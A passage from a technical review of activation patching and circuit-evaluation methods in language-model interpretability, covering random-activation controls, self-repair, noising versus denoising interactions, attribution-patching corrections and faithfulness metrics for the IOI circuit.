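Some of the rescue may still come from copying the answer. The prompts that supplied the patches ended with the same pair of words as the prompts that received them, and the circuit includes heads that retrieve the predicted word. Wessel argues against this explanation because patching only the retrieval heads in Gemma gave 17.5% on ABA, compared with 56.0% for the whole circuit. The argument is weaker for ABB, where those heads alone gave 42.5% in Gemma and 60.0% in Qwen, compared with 72.5% and 85.0% for the whole circuit.

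### When random activations find important heads

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested patching on 32 maths word problems with Qwen2.5-0.5B, using random activations and mismatched prompts as controls. They took head outputs from runs in which the model wrote out its reasoning and inserted them into runs in which it answered directly. One measure of success was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output distributions of the patched and reasoning runs, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. Patching the selected heads together reduced the average divergence from 0.387 to 0.242. Activations from a different problem reduced it less, and random activations did not reproduce the improvement.

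Their random control is stricter than inserting noise into heads they had already chosen. They inserted a random activation into every head, selected the heads that happened to move the output closest to the reasoning run, and patched those together. The selection step matters because picking the best of many patches will make even useless ones look helpful. The control is still not quite equal, since the search with real activations tried several types of word for each head, while the random search had only one activation per head.

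The next experiment gives more reason for caution. Dura and colleagues disabled the heads that each search had selected by divergence, then measured the model's accuracy.

| Heads disabled | Problems with written reasoning | Problems with a direct answer | Bare equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Selected with real activations | 0.0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Selected with random activations | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
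| Chosen at random | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

Disabling the heads selected with random activations damaged written reasoning nearly as much as disabling those selected with real ones. The difference between 0% and 12.5% accuracy is four problems out of 32. For direct answers, disabling the heads selected with random activations did more damage. Dura and colleagues recognise that their random search tends to find heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. The search with real activations may partly do the same, so a large drop in accuracy after disabling its heads is weak evidence that they specialise in reasoning.

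In other studies, random activations have ranged from damaging to surprisingly helpful. In a separate experiment, Wessel added a vector built from the circuit's outputs to Gemma's residual stream, which raised accuracy on ABB from 11.0% to 88.5%. A random vector of the same length lowered it to 0.5%. Adding a vector of that length is therefore not enough by itself to raise accuracy, but the random vector can't serve as a neutral baseline because it was harmful.

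In Qwen2.5-14B, Labiosa and colleagues found that inserting clean states into the early third of the layers rescued 73.1% of the answers that noise in the question had made wrong, compared with 71.1% for the middle third and 42.3% for the late third. But inserting random noise also rescued 20.5%, which they acknowledge weakens any conclusion about the size of the effect.

Subtracting the control leaves 52.6, 50.6 and 21.8 percentage points. The three parts of the network keep the same order, so it is still plausible that early and middle layers matter more. But random noise alone produced nearly half of the apparent effect in the late layers. If a study had set its threshold at 20%, a patch with no useful information would have passed.

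The control result may be high because the test includes only answers that were wrong before the patch. A disturbance that changes answers in both directions would then seem only to help, because the test doesn't count correct answers that become wrong. Applying the same random patches to questions the model answered correctly despite the noise would show how many correct answers the patches make wrong.

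## Why components that matter are missed

Lowering the threshold recovers a missed component if its measured effect is small and in the expected direction, but not if the effect is zero or has the wrong sign. Both kinds of miss occur in the IOI circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts, and measured how far the logit difference fell.

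The 12 heads with the largest effects all belong to the published circuit. Lowering the threshold from 0.294, the effect of the twelfth head, to 0.045 adds nine more circuit heads and 12 heads outside the circuit. The other five circuit heads have negative effects, because noising them raised the logit difference, so no positive threshold will include them.

Ranking by absolute effect recovers four of these five heads. One of them, the name mover 9.6, has an effect of −0.473, which makes it look like a head that hurts performance. The fifth, the backup head 9.0, has an effect of −0.024, which is hard to distinguish from that of a head that does nothing.

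### When other heads compensate

Removing a component understates its importance if other parts of the network make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) named this compensation and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that it replaced about 70% of the original contribution. At that rate, removing a component that adds 2 to a logit lowers the logit by only 0.6, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5 but not a threshold of 1. The 70% figure comes from layers of one 7-billion-parameter model, so it may not hold for single heads or other models.

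*The Hydra Effect* uses a toy model to distinguish two ways an intervention can have no effect. A component x takes its value u from the input, a later component f responds, and the output is y = x + f.

| Mechanism | Intact network | After setting x to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f always cancels x | f = −u, y = 0 | f = 0, y = 0 |
| Self-repair: f replaces x when x is missing | f = 0, y = u | f = u, y = u |

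Removing x has no effect on the output under either erasure or self-repair. Under erasure, this result fairly describes x, because its contribution never reaches the output, but under self-repair the test misses x, which produces the whole output of the intact network. We can distinguish the two cases by the value of f before the intervention.

Later work suggests that much of what looks like self-repair occurs because other parts of the network stop erasing a component's output once it is removed. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Rushing and Nanda attributed part of the compensation to a small number of neurons that behave this way. They attributed another part to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream and so enlarges what is left after a removal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also argues that the opposition to a component's output already exists in the intact model. On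 the IOI task, all seven heads that fitted its account of compensation were already opposing the component's output before the removal.

Genuine backups also exist. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that the backup head 10.6's direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers were missing, while a random head's stayed near zero. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both processes together. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the backup response grew, and the heads that suppress copying weakened until they had almost no effect.

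Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how the effects of individual IOI heads change once the three name movers are gone:

| Head | Published role | Noising effect, name movers intact | Noising effect, name movers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | +0.18 | +0.27 |
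| 10.1 | Backup name mover | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The two heads that changed most had been pushing the model away from the right answer, which fits the counterweight account. Of the four backup heads that behave like name movers (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10), only 10.6 became noticeably more important. The other three contribute about as much whether or not the name movers are removed, so "backup" may be the wrong name for them. However, Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the name movers' activations with those from a single corrupted prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues used average activations.

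### How a head's effect depends on the rest of the network

A component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing, and compensation is one example of this general problem. Vaidvanathan and colleagues make this dependence precise with four runs. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, M the component, M(a) its activation on the clean prompt, and Y the output measure, here the logit difference.

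| Run | Prompt | Activation of the component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | a | M(a) | Y(a) |
| Corrupted | a′ | M(a′) | Y(a′) |
| Denoising patch | a′ | M(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Noising patch | a | M(a′) | Y(a, M(a′)) |

Denoising measures what they call the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE):

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

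Both formulas compare the same two activations of the component. In the first, the rest of the network starts from the corrupted prompt, and in the second from the clean one. The difference between the two effects is the interaction (INT):

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

Noising therefore measures NIE = PIE + INT. (Some authors use "natural indirect effect" for the quantity called PIE here.) If the component's effect is the same in both settings, INT is 0. An input to an AND gate has a PIE of 0 and an NIE of 1, so its INT is 1. An input to an OR gate has a PIE of 1 and an NIE of 0, so its INT is −1.

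The name mover 9.9 has the largest PIE of all 144 heads. Inserting its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575. But its INT is −2.281, so its NIE is only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. That drops it from first place to twelfth, and a threshold of 0.3 would miss it. Here are the effects of nine heads from the published circuit:

| Head | Published role | PIE | Rank by PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by NIE |
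|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 142 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | 12 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 128 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 7 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 5 |
| 2.2 | Previous-token | −0.008 | 123 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 26 |
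| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 1 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 |

Ranking by PIE instead would return the name movers to the top but miss the heads that support them. The circuit's nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, head 5.5, does by PIE. These heads detect that a name occurred twice and pass that information on. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring one of them alone has almost no effect. Even head 8.6, the most important by NIE, ranks 133rd by PIE.

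Vaidvanathan and colleagues propose using INT as a diagnostic. The name movers and five of the eight backup heads have a negative INT, while the S-inhibition, duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have a positive one. A large INT is a reason to look further at a head, but it doesn't show which other heads it interacts with or whether it is a backup. Removing the name movers hardly changes the effect of head 10.10, which has an INT of −0.368, but makes the effect of head 10.2 grow sixfold, even though its INT is only −0.074.

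### Why similar prompts make the two directions agree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by NIE and by PIE, always with exact patching. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly on some tasks and hardly at all on others:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation between NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
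| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the subject–verb task, the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. A formula that Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove explains why such small differences produce little interaction:

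INT = δM · H · δB

Here δM is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs. δB is the same difference for everything that bypasses the component, such as the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. H is the average curvature of the output measure, or how quickly its slope changes as the residual stream changes. If the output measure is linear in the residual stream, H and the interaction are both zero.

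Suppose the output is z + 0.1z², where z is a single number in the residual stream and starts at 0. If the component and its bypass each add 1, PIE is 1.1, NIE is 2.4 − 1.1 = 1.3, and INT is 0.2, or 18% of PIE. If each adds only 0.1, PIE is 0.101 and INT is 0.002, or 2% of PIE. PIE shrinks roughly in proportion to the component's change, but INT shrinks in proportion to the product of both changes.

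Noising and denoising give the same answer when the prompts are similar, but this agreement isn't evidence that a list of heads is complete, because both can miss the same ones. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the names in the IOI sentence instead of using three unrelated names, all four induction heads fell out of the top 26 by NIE, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names.

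INT was practically zero in 99 of the 129 compiled transformers for a different reason. Their compiler stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A patch can interact with the rest only if the same operation also reads something else that the corruption changes, for instance when it compares two counts. Even in the other 30 programs, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output.

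### When groups behave differently from their members

Removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small does less damage than removing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised each group as a whole:

| Heads removed | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two groups were independent, removing both would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19, but the actual drop is about 2.5 smaller. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is in place, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone, so removing them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, removing everything lowered the logit difference less than removing the circuit alone, so a few unusual prompts can't account for the result.

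The same calculation works for two components A and B:

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction between two components is how much the effect of removing one changes when the other is already removed. For the S-inhibition head 8.6 and the induction head 5.5, the separate effects are 1.214 and 1.082 and the cross-interaction is −0.503, so removing both has an effect of 1.793. Head 8.6 relies on information from 5.5, so it has less to pass on when 5.5 is removed. Patching such heads separately overstates their combined effect but still identifies both.

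A positive cross-interaction between two helpful components leads to misses. In the greater-than task, removing the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the measure by 0.374, and removing the MLP in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Their functions overlap, so each partly compensates for the loss of the other, and comparing their separate effects to a threshold underrates both.

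A positive cross-interaction alone doesn't establish redundancy. Head 8.6 also has one, of 0.630, with the negative name mover 10.7. It is positive because removing 8.6 halves the harm that 10.7 does, from −1.25 to −0.62, not because 10.7 covers for 8.6.

### How gradient estimates miss components

All of these figures for GPT-2 come from exact patching, which often takes too much computation in large models. For a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. Attribution patching estimates all their effects at once, but its estimates miss some components that exact patching would find.

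Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe two causes. The first is saturation. A head computes its attention weights with a function that flattens out near 0 and 1, where the gradient is almost zero. If only one key changes, its weight is 1/(1 + e^−s) for a score s. Suppose s is 8 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. The weight then falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at s = 8 is only 0.000335, so extrapolating in a straight line from there gives a drop of 0.003, which is more than 250 times too small.

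Their fix applies to queries and keys, the vectors from which a head calculates its attention weights. They recalculate the weights exactly with the patched query or key, then use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all of a model's queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On a factual recall prompt in Pythia-12B, the fix removed most of the misses among attention components.

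The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To deal with this, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call GradDrop. For each layer in turn, they block the gradient through that layer and calculate a new set of estimates. They add up the absolute values and divide by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer version of the example:

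| Layer with the gradient blocked | Absolute estimate |
|---|---|
| The layer that carries the indirect effect | 1.00 |
| The neuron's own layer | 0 |
| Each of the other ten layers | 0.01 |

The sum is 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10, so the neuron no longer looks unimportant. The match with the true effect is a coincidence. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

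The combination of both fixes is AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues use it only to decide what to patch exactly. They go down the list from the largest estimate and measure each component's real effect. This exposes false positives, so they are mainly concerned about misses, which never reach the top of the list. To find out how large a remaining miss could be, they use random groups:

1. They set aside the components with the highest estimates, for example the top 1,024.
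2. They noise many random subsets of the rest, choosing each component with the same probability.
3. For every component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't.
4. They calculate the smallest effect size that they can rule out for all the remaining components at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

In one test where AtP\* had missed a large component, the bound indicated it fairly early. In another test, where AtP\* had missed nothing large, the bound kept tightening with more samples.

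The bound covers the effect of noising one component in an otherwise clean run. It doesn't cover redundant components, because exact patching misses those too. Suppose either of two components is enough to perform a task, noising both has an effect of 1, and each noised subset includes a given component with probability 0.1. The subsets containing the first component have an average effect of 0.1, because only a tenth of them also contain the second. A researcher could therefore rule out any single-component effect above 0.2 and still miss both components.

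### Correcting the estimate for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to the path from the patched component to the output. The curvature of that whole path was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself, and the two hardly correlated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the local curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

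They therefore add the next term of the expansion, which includes the curvature of the network downstream:

corrected effect = g · δ + ½ · δ · H · δ

Here δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient, and H contains the second derivatives of the output measure. One extra backward pass gives the product Hδ, so a researcher doesn't have to calculate H itself. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide δ into several steps and recalculate the gradient and the curvature at each one.

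The saturated attention weight from earlier shows why the steps matter:

| Method | Estimated change in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.003 |
| One second-order step | −0.020 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.95 |
| Exact patching | −0.88 |

At s = 8 the curvature is almost as small as the slope, so a single correction there still misses 98% of the change. Taking five steps reaches the part of the curve where the weight falls.

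In their experiments, Zhang and Wang looked at the five components with the largest exact effects and divided the average error by the range of the exact effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
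| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well on the IOI task in two of the models. In Pythia-410M, using one step makes the error more than twice as large, because the change in activation is too large for the expansion to be accurate. On factual recall, the estimates remain poor at every number of steps tested. Five steps require ten backward passes per head and prompt, compared with one for attribution patching.

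To decide which estimates to trust, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, they tested whether a ratio above 0.3 predicts an error of more than 50%. The rule flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. They recommend correcting only the flagged components to save compute. Since calculating the ratio already requires the one-step correction, this saves compute only when the correction uses several steps.

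The correction improves accuracy more than it improves the list of heads. On the IOI task in GPT-2, attribution patching already found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects, and the correction found all 20. Zhang and Wang's example of a recovered head is 4.11, which they call a duplicate-token head, though it is a previous-token head in the published circuit. It ranks 7th by exact patching, 27th by attribution patching and 12th after the correction. They didn't compare their method with AtP\*, so it is unclear which would recover more misses.

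### Running both directions and patching groups

More accurate estimates of patching effects only get closer to the result of exact patching, so researchers have to change the state of the rest of the network to find components that exact patching misses.

The cheapest way is to run both directions. That takes 288 patched runs per prompt pair for the heads of GPT-2 small instead of 144, and INT follows from the same runs. The rankings by Vaidvanathan and colleagues allow a direct comparison:

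| Heads kept | Circuit heads found, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Top 26 by noising | 19 |
| Top 26 by denoising | 14 |
| Every head on either list | 23 |
| Top 42 by noising | 21 |
| Top 42 by denoising | 15 |

The combined list contains 35 to 42 heads, depending on how many heads outside the circuit appear on both lists. It therefore includes more of the circuit than a single list of at least the same length. The three heads still missing, 10.7, 11.10 and 11.2, have negative effects in both directions, so selecting heads by the absolute value of their effects would find them.

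A second option is to remove a group and repeat the search. After removing the three name movers, a researcher needs only 141 more patched runs to test the remaining heads. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 would now pass a threshold of 0.2, which they did not before. Head 9.0, which does best under denoising, would still not pass. However, the researcher has to know which group to remove, and Wang and colleagues already knew the name movers when they looked for backups.

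Without such knowledge, a researcher could patch every pair of heads, which takes 10,296 runs per prompt pair for GPT-2 small. Patching every group of three would take 487,344. Observing the intact model can narrow the search. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how strongly each of its heads attends to the right name, which separated the backup name movers from other heads well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96. This method works only for researchers who know what kind of attention to look for.

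### Searching for the whole set at once

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare three ways to choose a set of attention heads with a large joint effect. Their prompts are unfinished sentences such as "The technician told the customer that she", and the corrupted version ends in "he". They replace the attention weights of the selected heads with those from the corrupted prompt. They measure the effect as the proportional change in the ratio between the probabilities of an anti-stereotypical and a stereotypical continuation.

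- Top-k selection patches each head once and keeps the k heads with the largest separate effects.
- Greedy selection starts with the best head, keeps it patched, and tests which other head adds most. It repeats this until the set is full.
- Learned selection gives every head a dial between 0 (its own value) and 1 (the patched value). Gradient descent adjusts all the dials together to increase the joint effect. Growing penalties push each dial towards 0 or 1 and reduce the number that are on, until few enough remain.

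The table shows results for WinoGender, a set of such sentences, when each method selected 10% or 40% of the heads:

| Model | Method | Effect at 10% | Effect at 40% | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Top-k | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 small | Greedy | 0.040 | 0.050 | 23.03 |
| GPT-2 small | Learned | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 medium | Top-k | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| GPT-2 medium | Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.28 |
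| GPT-2 medium | Learned | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.56 |
| GPT-2 XL | Top-k | 0.155 | 0.188 | 29.38 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 0.159 | 0.212 | 3.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Top-k | 0.450 | 0.366 | 10.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Learned | 0.366 | 2.449 | 1.90 |

Greedy selection is slow because it retests all the remaining heads after every choice. Selecting 40% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes about 6,700 tests instead of 144, or 46 times as many, which matches the measured times. Yan and colleagues left greedy selection out for the two larger models in the table because it would have taken more than two days. The time for learned selection doesn't depend directly on the number of heads, so its speed advantage grows with the size of the model.

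The joint methods gain little for small sets. With 10% of the heads, greedy selection beats top-k by 8% in GPT-2 small and 9% in GPT-2 medium, and these leads grow to 14% and 16% with 40% of the heads. In Llama-3.2-1B, top-k's joint effect falls as it adds heads, although each head ranked highly on its own. But top-k does best in that model with 10% of the heads, which contradicts Yan and colleagues' statement that their learned method does better for all models and set sizes. The learned set's jump to 2.449 also needs caution, because the measure is a ratio without an upper limit and patching 40% of the heads may put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

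A joint search can also miss components that an earlier step excluded. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, looked for the heads that five models use to copy a domain name or IP address from the prompt. They selected 20 heads by testing each head separately and up to ten through a greedy search. The two sets had a Jaccard index of only 0.12 to 0.20, although their sizes allowed up to 0.5, yet removing either set did equal damage. Redundancy would produce this result. But the greedy search could choose only from the 30 heads that did the most damage when removed alone, so it could not select a head that had no effect on its own.

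Even with all heads available, a greedy search that noises heads one at a time can miss important ones at its first step. If two heads feed an OR gate, noising either one alone has no more effect than noising a head that does nothing. The researcher can avoid this problem by noising every head first and then restoring them one at a time. Restoring either of the two heads then brings the behaviour back, provided that it doesn't depend on a third head that is still corrupted.

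## Checking the identified set as a whole

A component's patching effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, so a list of large effects doesn't show that those components together produce the behaviour. They may all rely on something the search missed, or several of them may duplicate one another. In the IOI task, the three name movers write the answer to the output, yet when Wang and colleagues disabled all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. To check a set as a whole, researchers remove either everything outside it or the set itself, then measure how much of the behaviour remains.

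### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well the identified set reproduces the full model's behaviour when the researcher replaces everything else. Mueller and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (LD set − LD empty) / (LD full − LD empty)

LD set is the logit difference when only the set is intact, LD full is the logit difference of the unaltered model, and LD empty is the logit difference after replacing every component. A set that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1, or 100%. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without LD empty. Their circuit had a logit difference of 3.10 and the full model 3.56, which gives 87%.

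Harmful components also affect this percentage, so it doesn't measure the share of the mechanism that the researchers have found. Suppose components A, B and C raise the logit difference by 3, 2 and 1, D lowers it by 2, and their effects add up.

| Components kept | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 4 | 100% |
| A, B and C | 6 | 150% |
| A and C | 4 | 100% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

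The set of A, B and C scores 150% because it leaves out D. The set of A and C gets a perfect score even though it lacks half the components, because the two omissions cancel out.

Something similar may have happened in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues tried a 13-head version that left out the backup and negative name movers and some of the heads that detect repetition. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46, so the smaller circuit scored better on faithfulness despite being less complete.

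### Completeness and minimality

Completeness catches a set that works but leaves out a duplicate. Suppose two separate groups of heads can each perform a task, and a researcher finds only the first. That group alone is 100% faithful. But if the researcher removes it from both the set and the full model, the set has nothing left and the model still does the task. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the circuit C with the model M after removing the same components K from both:

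incompleteness for K = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference. A complete circuit has a low score for every possible set K of removed heads. With 26 heads there are about 67 million choices of K, so "Interpretability in the Wild" tested random subsets, whole groups such as the name movers, and subsets that a greedy search built to make the score as high as possible. The first two kinds gave low scores, so the circuit matches the model under the removals that researchers would naturally try. The greedy search, however, found removals where the two differ widely, with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

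Minimality is the opposite check, for components the set doesn't need. Removing one head at a time isn't enough, since a head with a backup would look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues allowed themselves to remove a group K first, and then measured how much removing head v changed the result:

minimality for v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

For every head, they found a K that gave a score of at least 1% of the original logit difference, or about 0.04. The test is lenient because the researcher chooses the K that makes each head look useful.

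Removing components one at a time can also make useless components look necessary. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a network that outputs 1 when an odd number of its components are 1. Suppose a set contains component A, which carries the right answer, and components B and C, which both copy an irrelevant input. The copies always cancel out, so the set gives the right output. Removing any one of the three makes the output wrong for some inputs, so all three look necessary, but the output stays right if B and C are removed together.

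Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components to a faithful set never makes it unfaithful, a greedy search that removes one component at a time ends with a set from which no component or group of components can be removed without making it unfaithful. Language models with negative name movers don't meet this condition under ordinary faithfulness scores, because adding such a head can move the score away from 100%.

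### Hypothesis tests for circuits

There is no obvious threshold for deciding whether a faithfulness of 87% is high enough. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced that judgement with five statistical tests, each of which either rejects its null hypothesis or does not.

| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the data |
|---|---|---|
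| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on about half of the prompts (40% to 60%) | Do not reject it |
| Independence | Once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score is unrelated to the full model's score | Do not reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, in over 90% of comparisons | Do not reject it for any edge |
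| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Reject it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one in at most 90% of comparisons | Reject it |

For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues needed to know how much removing an irrelevant edge changes the score. They added a random route to the circuit, assumed it was irrelevant, and removed one of its edges. Repeating this thousands of times gave a null distribution. They also applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

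The tests covered six circuits, including two from transformers that researchers had compiled from written programs. One of the six, the induction circuit, continues a repeated pattern, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
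| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing one of these three tests is more informative than passing it, because a circuit passes whenever the data contain too little evidence against it. Almost any circuit would pass in a study with few prompts, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test counts only which of the two scores is higher on each prompt, not by how much, so a circuit fails if it scores 0.001 too low on every prompt but passes if it scores far too high on half of them and far too low on the rest.

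The greater-than and IOI circuits fell well short of minimality. Removing the least important edges first, Shi and colleagues could cut about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit without making either noticeably less faithful. As they removed edges from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, which they link to heads that work against the right answer.

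### Random circuits as a baseline

All four circuits from trained models did much better in the comparisons with random circuits. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit from complete paths from input to output, which makes it a fairer comparison than the scattered edges used in the word-copying study on Pythia. They drew 100 random circuits for each test, so a circuit had to beat at least 96 to pass at the 5% level.

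The random circuits are usually the same size as the candidate, but larger ones were also tested. The docstring and induction circuits still outperformed random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits did so even at 90%. These results are less impressive than they sound, because even a large random circuit is likely to miss an edge the task needs. If a task needs 100 particular edges and a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 90%, the chance that it includes all 100 is about 0.003%. A candidate that contains the needed edges and hundreds of useless ones would outperform the random circuits just as easily.

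The result of a partial necessity test depends on where the random circuits are drawn from. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could also include edges from the candidate circuit, the docstring circuit no longer passed the test.

On the IOI and greater-than tasks, Shi and colleagues found that removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit, much as removing all 144 heads did less damage than removing the 26 IOI heads. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, but not when they set activations to zero. They conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit isn't enough to establish its quality.

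### What replaces the rest of the network

Faithfulness also depends on whether the test replaces activations with zeros or with values from a corrupted prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test.

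| Change to the test | Faithfulness of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Replace edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use activations from one corrupted prompt instead of an average over many | Lower |
| Replace the heads at every token, including those where the circuit uses them | Lower |
| Calculate the average activation from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other order |
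| Average the percentages of single prompts instead of dividing two averages | Higher |

Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. The median was well above 100% for the variant closest to the published claim, which replaces edges and distinguishes between token positions. Wang and colleagues' 87% therefore depends on how they tested their circuit as well as on the circuit itself. Miller and colleagues suggest that a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to include different edges.

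A two-prompt example shows why the order of averaging matters. Suppose the full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages gives (75% + 1,000%)/2, or 538%. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the prompts covered a wide range. A circuit can have a good average score while being far too strong on some prompts and far too weak on others, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases too.

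The choice of replacement activations partly defines the task, so there is no single correct replacement. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that a name should come next. Replacing them with their average over similar sentences preserves that information and removes only what distinguishes one name from another. When a study makes a specific claim, the test should match it. For example, if the claimed circuit consists of edges, the test should replace edges.

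### Networks with known circuits

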